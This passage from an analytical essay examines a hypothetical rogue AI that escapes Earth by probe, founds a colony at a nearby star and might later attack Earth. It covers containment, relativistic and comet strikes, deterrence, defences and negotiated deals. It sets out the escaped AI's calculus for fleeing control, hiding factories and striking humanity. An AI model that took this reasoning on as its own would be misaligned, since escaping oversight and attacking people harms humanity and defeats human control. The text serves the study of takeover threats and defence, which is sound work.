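times as much equipment as the colony started with to match it on arrival. With yearly doubling, a four-year head start requires 16 times as much and a ten-year head start about 1,000 times as much. Settlers who controlled the Sun's energy might manage even that. Delivering 1,000 payloads of 100 tonnes each at 0.5*c*, with rockets for braking, would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in one second, before losses. But if the colony doubled every month, a head start of only one year would require about 4,000 times as much equipment, and after a few more years no shipment could be large enough.

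Newcomers with equipment equal to the colony's could still lose, since the colony could fire at them while they braked. Once inside the system, though, they would no longer have to fight across light years, and they could also try to cut off the colony's energy. Stone notes that rivals around the same star can shade each other's collectors by building their own closer in. Each side would then keep building further inward until the collectors grew too hot to work or began to melt.

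Millidge leaves out hacking and espionage, though he expects cyber defence to win in the long run between mature AI civilisations. A new colony might be an exception. If the escaped AI's makers had kept a copy of it, they could study the copy for weaknesses and test ways of deceiving it. The colony could protect itself by redesigning its own mind, but that would risk changing its goals.

### Whether the star is worth the fight

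Millidge thinks that war between mature civilisations is rarely worthwhile. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI and its risks, is less certain. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked him whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in space. Shulman agreed that distance seems to favour the defender. An attacker can send only a little material to another star for a given amount of energy, some of it will explode when it hits dust, and the defender already has a whole system's resources.

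But stars last for a very long time. Shulman suggested that an attack might take a thousand years of one star's output and win another star for a billion years. Even a very wasteful attack could then be worthwhile. If *p* is the chance of success and both stars are equally bright, the expected gain exceeds what the attack uses when

*p* × 1,000,000,000 > 1,000

The attack is therefore worthwhile on average if its chance of success exceeds one in a million. This reasoning is most relevant when a large civilisation surrounds a small one, as aligned settlers might surround a rogue colony.

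A defender could leave attackers with very little to gain by using up its star. Ordinary stars release their energy slowly, but Shulman considered whether a defender might drop a star's matter into a black hole and extract most of the usable energy before the attackers arrived. It could then use that energy to fight. Shulman thought this would favour defence, but he didn't claim to know whether stars would end up safe from conquest.

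Millidge and Shulman disagree partly because Millidge considers a war between equal powers, which use large amounts of energy for millions of years without either being able to win, while Shulman allows for an attacker so much larger than the defender that it doesn't need to fight efficiently. Greenblatt gives an 80% estimate that space conflict is defence-dominant, but that estimate concerned whether the first arrival can protect its resources with little effort, so it doesn't settle how such an unequal war would end.

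Aligned settlers would also have different reasons to fight. If they only wanted energy, they would have no reason to attack the colony until the empty stars ran out. They might attack sooner to stop the AI from spreading or threatening them. Sandberg suggests that one civilisation might also want to take resources away from another that uses them to cause suffering. Burning the star would do little to deter settlers with either motive because, although they would regret the waste, it would leave the AI with less energy for anything else.

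### Containing a colony that nobody can remove

If removing the colony proved too hard, settlers could try to contain it by settling the stars the AI might want and watching for arrivals. They couldn't blockade the colony's star, because a coasting probe is small, dark and easy to miss. But a probe arriving at a settled star would have to brake, where people with established industry could see it. The large advantages that Millidge attributes to an established defender would then favor the settlers.

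This requires settlers to arrive early enough. Suppose both sides fly at the same speed, the colony can launch probes *R* years after it is founded, and an outpost needs *m* years after arrival before it can destroy an incoming probe. A flight that stops at the colony's star can't be shorter than a direct flight from the Sun. To have an outpost ready at every other star, the settlers therefore only have to start launching within

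*R* − *m*

years of the AI's escape. If the colony needs 31 years and an outpost needs five, they have 26 years. But the colony could send one small probe long before it could launch thousands. If it managed this after five years, the settlers would have to leave on the same day as the original probe, or fly faster.

The number of outposts would be large, but a civilisation with the Sun's energy could supply them all. There are roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, and each would need only enough equipment to start its own industry. Stone thinks whoever controls the Sun would have the advantage over a rival who hurried to another star, because a Dyson swarm could send out probes sooner and in greater numbers. Stone even expects interstellar competition to have almost no effect on who controls the long-term future, since somebody will probably have won on Earth or in the solar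 system first.

A few probes could still get through. Some might avoid stars and settle on comets or planets drifting in interstellar space, where they could run on fusion fuel. Such colonies would grow slowly and stay faint, and nobody would have the resources to search every comet. Outposts would also have to maintain their defences constantly, because a beam from the colony would arrive without warning.

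The two sides might prefer a treaty to war. Forethought describes agreements that AI systems could enforce indefinitely, provided each side could verify that the other's military AIs and robots were built to obey the treaty. Inspectors might be able to check this between countries on Earth, but between stars each question and answer would take years, and telescopes could not show whether a machine was built to obey. The aligned side would probably need inspectors inside the colony, and a rogue AI would have little reason to admit them unless it expected to lose a war.

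Time could help either side. If containment worked, the settlers could eventually hold thousands of stars while the colony held only one, a far greater advantage than either of Stone's ratios would require for an attack. Over the same period, the colony could take its star apart and scatter itself across a region much larger than a planetary system. The settlers could then destroy anything they found, but they might never be sure they had found everything.

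## Whether the escaped AI could return to attack Earth

If people could not catch the probe or remove its colony, the colony might eventually attack them. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that defenders who stayed on Earth would lose such a war because an AI in space could gather far more energy and material than one planet offers.

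### The argument that defenders need resources in space

If friendly AIs stayed at home, a hostile AI that got away could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth or steer an extinction-level asteroid at Earth. The author doubts that anything based on Earth could stop either attack, and proposes a general rule: defenders need enough resources to defeat any weapon that somebody could build from the resources they leave unclaimed, and enough scientific knowledge to defeat any weapon based on discoveries they haven't made.

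The law could slow the defenders down. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defending AI would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could take resources on Earth or beyond it without anyone's consent. Defenders could openly use public money and work with the authorities, which would help a great deal if governments approved a large space industry soon after the escape. A ten-year wait for approval would give the colony another decade to grow.

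A reader of the forum post replied that large structures in space are fragile, and that a projectile from Earth might wreck a thin, wide mirror with far fewer resources than the AI had used to build it. The reader therefore expected Earth to have the advantage at first, but to lose it once the AI could collect far more energy than anyone can generate on a planet. The author largely agreed, but answered that an AI farther away could build up the same strength out of Earth's reach.

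That answer is correct about projectiles, which would take years to reach another star. But distance also makes the AI's attack harder. Taken literally, the author's rule would require defenders to claim every reachable galaxy. On Jordan Stone's estimates of the defender's advantage (1:5 to 1:20), however, defenders using 5% to 20% of the Sun's output could hold off a colony that used a Sun-like star's entire output. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so people confined to Earth would lose to a developed colony, but people who had industrialised the solar system might be safe for some time.

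Humans would not be safe forever if they left every other star to the AI. If its colonies spread in hops of five light years at 0.5*c* and stopped for 20 years at each star, they could hold more than 300 star systems after two centuries. That is far more than either of Stone's ratios would require to defeat defenders who held only the Sun.

### The earliest possible return

Let *a* be the distance to the colony, *v* the speed of the first probe, *R* the build-up time and *u* the speed of whatever the colony sends back. The attack reaches Earth after

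*a*/*v* + *R* + *a*/*u*

years. If the probe flies to the nearest star at 0.5*c* and the build-up takes 20 years, a beam could arrive about 33 years after the launch, and craft travelling at 0.5*c* after 37 years. A projectile at 0.9*c* would arrive about six months after the beam.

| Speed of the first probe | Build-up time | Earliest beam | Earliest craft at the same speed as the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
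| 0.5c | 5 years | 18 years | 22 years |
| 0.5c | 20 years | 33 years | 37 years |
| 0.5c | 31 years | 44 years | 48 years |
| 0.1c | 20 years | 67 years | 105 years |
| 0.1c | 500 years | 547 years | 585 years |

How much warning Earth would have depends on whether anyone sees the launch. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, estimated that a telescope like Hubble might detect a large fusion craft approaching at 0.12*c* when it was 10 to 20 AU away, which would leave 12 to 24 hours before impact. The next table compares the warning times for a launch seen at the nearest star and a craft first seen at 20 AU.

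| Attack | Warning if people see the launch | Warning if they first see it 20 AU away |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | None | None |
| Projectile at 0.99c | 16 days | Less than 2 minutes |
| Projectile at 0.9c | Less than 6 months | 18 minutes |
| Craft at 0.5c | 4.25 years | 2.8 hours |
| Craft at 0.1c | 38 years | 25 hours |

The colony's growth could give a longer warning. Light from its construction travels as fast as its beam, so if the colony becomes visible ten years before it fires, people on Earth have ten years to prepare, however far away it is. A colony that doubles every year and first becomes visible when it uses a thousandth of its star's light would need about ten more years to capture all of it. If it doubled every month, it would need about ten months. The colony might also attack well before it finished.

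### What it would take to devastate Earth

By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne projectile hitting Earth at 0.5*c* would release as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. This would be catastrophic but probably would not end humanity. To match the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the AI would need a projectile of roughly 3,000 tonnes travelling at 0.9*c*.

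With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, the colony could gather that energy in five years using ten million square kilometres of collectors, about the area of Canada, at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, so it wouldn't need a Dyson swarm. The launcher is a bigger obstacle. A coilgun that accelerated its payload at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be eight times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun to reach 0.9*c*. A colony that started with one small factory might well need more than 20 years to build one.

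An attacker could also use objects already in the solar system. *Colder Wars*, an essay on deterrence in space, suggests pushing bodies out of the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy objects beyond Neptune, towards the inner planets. A comet as heavy as Halley's, at 200 billion tonnes or more, would hit Earth at around 50 kilometres per second. It would carry about as much energy as the 3,000-tonne projectile, and most of that energy would come from the Sun's gravity.

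A comet dropped toward Earth from 40 AU would take about 45 years to arrive and would brighten as it warmed. The essay calls such an attack impossible to prevent, but people would probably have years to push the comet aside, unless the AI defended it. *Colder Wars* notes that lasers dug into the comet could shoot at anything sent to deflect it, and would only have to last until the impact.

An AI returning from another star at 0.5*c* could not complete this attack until more than 80 years after its escape. An AI that had left a hidden factory in the Kuiper Belt could start much sooner. Searching the solar system for equipment the AI left behind would therefore be at least as urgent as watching the nearest stars.

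### Why Earth's predictable orbit matters

In the video on Beren Millidge's analysis, Wiblin points out that anyone can predict Earth's orbit billions of years ahead. By the time a beam arrived from the nearest star, a moving habitat could be far from its expected position, but Earth would be where the AI had calculated.

People couldn't move Earth out of the way of an attack. Moving it by its own radius in about four years would require changing its speed by a few centimetres per second, which would mean throwing more than a million billion tonnes of rock into space at 100 kilometres per second.

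Wiblin thinks aliens are very unlikely to destroy Earth in the next thousand years, because none has done so in the past billion years. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that people had just built, which would know where Earth is and what is on it.

### What the AI would gain

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI would be safer without them. This reason would be stronger for an escaped AI, because the people it fled might already have a rival AI on their side.

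In a comment on that post, Paul Christiano estimated that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that sparing people would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and reduce its long-run resources by well under a billionth. Greenblatt also thinks an AI would likely have at least a slight reason to keep people alive.

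Both estimates mainly describe an AI that has already won. Christiano and Greenblatt each make exceptions for AIs that are fighting powerful rivals, and Greenblatt adds that an AI's slight concern for people would do little to protect them if killing them helped it keep power. An AI that had lost on Earth and feared pursuit would fit these exceptions better than the general rule.

An escaped AI would gain little by attacking to capture the Sun, which is one of 250 billion stars in the galaxy, most of them undefended. It could gain much more by stopping aligned settlers from launching, since those settlers might otherwise take most of the reachable universe.

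But the attack would come late even for that purpose. Suppose all craft on both sides travel at a fraction *v* of light speed, and the AI's beam arrives just before the settlers would have started. The colony's own probes left when the beam did, so they already have enough of a lead to win (1 + *v*)/2 of the distant sky. The attack can therefore add at most

(1 − *v*)/2

This share is 45% at 0.1*c*, 25% at 0.5*c* and 0.5% at 0.99*c*. Even 25% would be about 600 million galaxies, enough to justify a war for an AI with an unbounded goal. However, attacking would not stop craft that the settlers had already launched. The AI would gain more from an attack if it expected the settlers to develop much faster craft later.

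The attack would also be a poor way to prevent pursuit. With a 20-year build-up, people would have 33 years to send craft after the colony before any beam could reach them. Firing would also reveal the position of an AI that had stayed hidden, so one that wanted only a quiet backup would have good reason not to attack.

### The risk of retaliation

Korhonen argues that Cold War deterrence would carry over to space. An attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victims' ability to strike back, and avoid provoking anyone else. If the chances of these are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄, the chance of a counterattack is

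1 − *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄

This comes to 18.5% if each chance is 95%, and 34% if each is 90%. To bring it below 1%, each chance would have to be about 99.75%. The formula somewhat overstates the attacker's risk because it assumes that every failure leads to a counterattack, when survivors might prefer to hide.

An escaped AI would also know its target far better than Korhonen's aliens would. At a spacing of 200 light years, which Korhonen considers optimistic, the aliens' information would be at least 400 years out of date when they struck. The AI's information would be less than a decade old, and the AI would have operated in the solar system before it left.

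Human survivors of an attack could still be dangerous to the AI. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people could grow to seven billion in little more than 700 years at 1% a year, but the correct figure is about 1,400 years. Survivors with a self-copying factory wouldn't need to wait for the population to recover, because a factory that doubled every year would grow a billionfold in 30 years.

By contrast, *Colder Wars* predicts that deterrence will fail in space because victims may not know whom to blame. An attacker could attack with a body from the victims' own Kuiper Belt, or steal one from a third party's. This is a serious problem in a galaxy with many suspects, but people who knew that an AI had escaped would have one obvious suspect. If nobody had noticed the launch, they might have no idea where to retaliate.

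Deterrence would also weaken as the AI spread. Based on nuclear strategy on Earth, Korhonen suggests that an attacker may be deterred by the threat of losing as little as 1% to 10% of everything it has. An AI with a single colony could lose everything it had in space. If it had more than 100 equally valuable colonies, losing one would take away less than 1%.

The AI would also have to consider unknown observers. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an agent that has found a possible enemy and must decide whether to strike, cooperate or do neither, without knowing who else is nearby. In one example, the enemy is certain to keep attacking, so striking gives the agent the longest expected survival if nobody else is involved. If the agent thinks the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 44.5%, striking remains the better choice over two later rounds, whatever else it believes.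 Over 200 rounds, that limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, whether striking is better depends on the agent's other beliefs about the unseen party.

An AI that hoped to survive for millions of years would therefore need to be nearly certain that it was alone before it could ignore everyone else. Attacking might still make sense, since the AI might have good reasons to expect no interference. The result doesn't apply to an AI that knows every other choice would destroy it. People could strengthen the AI's doubts by sending out craft and keeping the craft's positions secret.

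### Which defences could be ready in time

In the example with a 20-year build-up, the first possible attack would come about 33 years after the escape. Once a fast weapon was on its way, people would have months at most to respond, so nearly every useful defence would already have to be in place.

Telescopes to watch the probe's likely destination could be ready within a few years. Earlier warning of a projectile that nobody saw leave would require sensors far out in its path. A warning from a sensor 1,000 AU from Earth could arrive about 15 hours before a projectile travelling at 0.9*c*, and one from 10,000 AU about six days before. To reach 1,000 AU within 33 years, a sensor would have to travel at about 144 kilometres per second, more than eight times as fast as Voyager 1. Reaching 10,000 AU in the same time would take ten times that speed.

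Dispersing civilisation beyond Earth would take longer. Wiblin thinks that people could almost certainly have backups of civilisation in random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years, but that would be much too late for an attack after 33 years. Self-copying factories might build the backups within decades, but most people would probably still live on Earth. *Colder Wars* notes that planetary defenders can dig hundreds of metres underground. With a few months' warning, many people could move into existing deep shelters, but there would be little time to build new ones.

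A debris screen like the one Stone and Millidge propose would work better against small probes than against a heavy projectile. If the screen had one grain per square metre, each weighing a hundred-millionth of a gram, a solid iron ball of 3,000 tonnes would hit about 60 grains. At 0.9*c*, the impacts would release less energy than 20 kilograms of TNT. The dust might blind the projectile's sensors, which would help to protect a moving habitat, but a projectile already on course for Earth wouldn't need them.

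Pushing the projectile aside would be easier if people saw the launch. A laser fired from Earth at that moment would reach a projectile travelling at 0.9*c* about three months before impact. A sideways push of 1.3 metres per second would then make it miss its aim point by 10,000 kilometres, if it couldn't steer back. But the defenders would have to hit a dark object a fifth of a light year away, and would need lasers well off to one side of its path to push it sideways.

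Breaking up the projectile could also work if defenders did it early enough. *Colder Wars* argues that a shattered projectile still delivers the same mass at the same speed, which is true if it is shattered in the last few minutes before impact. But if defenders shattered a projectile travelling at 0.5*c* when it was a light day away, and the fragments moved outward at one kilometre per second, they would spread over a disc about 170,000 kilometres in radius before they arrived. Little more than 0.1% of the material would hit Earth.

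For retaliation, *Colder Wars* suggests a fleet that waits in deep space, listens for a regular signal from home and attacks if the signal stops. People who already had interstellar craft might be able to build a small fleet in 33 years. They would have to trust its controller completely, because a fault in the signal could start a war. A safer version could wait for confirmation, because flights lasting decades remove the need for a quick response, as Korhonen notes.

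### Whether the two sides could make a deal

War destroys some of what each side is fighting over, so both could usually do better by agreeing on a division. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning everything, but a war would destroy a fifth of the total. The AI can then expect 48% of the original total from fighting, and its opponents can expect 32%. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 48% and 68% is better for both than fighting.

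In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses this kind of model to explain why AIs and people might fight anyway. They might disagree about who would win, because an AI's abilities are hard to measure. A growing AI might be unable to make a believable promise, since it could demand better terms once it was stronger. The two sides might also lack obvious limits to respect, such as sparing each other's cities.

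Distance would make the first two problems worse. Each side would see the other as it was more than four years earlier. If the colony doubled every year, it would grow about 360-fold between the time people sent a question and the time they received the answer. People might therefore prefer to attack while the colony was weak, which would give it a reason to strike first. The third problem might be easier to solve, because requiring each side to stay in its own star system is a simple limit, and either side could see a large violation.

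Goldstein's model is meant for AIs about as powerful as humanity. An overwhelmingly stronger AI would have little to lose in a war, so people would need to offer it a deal early. A radio message sent within about four years of the launch could reach the nearest star before a probe travelling at 0.5*c*. The message could offer the AI that star in return for staying there, which would be a tiny concession.

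Enforcing the deal would be harder. Forethought doubts that distant punishment can keep order between galaxies, because neighbours might not learn of a violation for millions of years and might then prefer not to get involved. People on Earth would learn of a violation at the nearest star within 4.25 years and would have a direct interest in responding. But an AI with an unbounded goal might keep its promise only until it was strong enough to break it.
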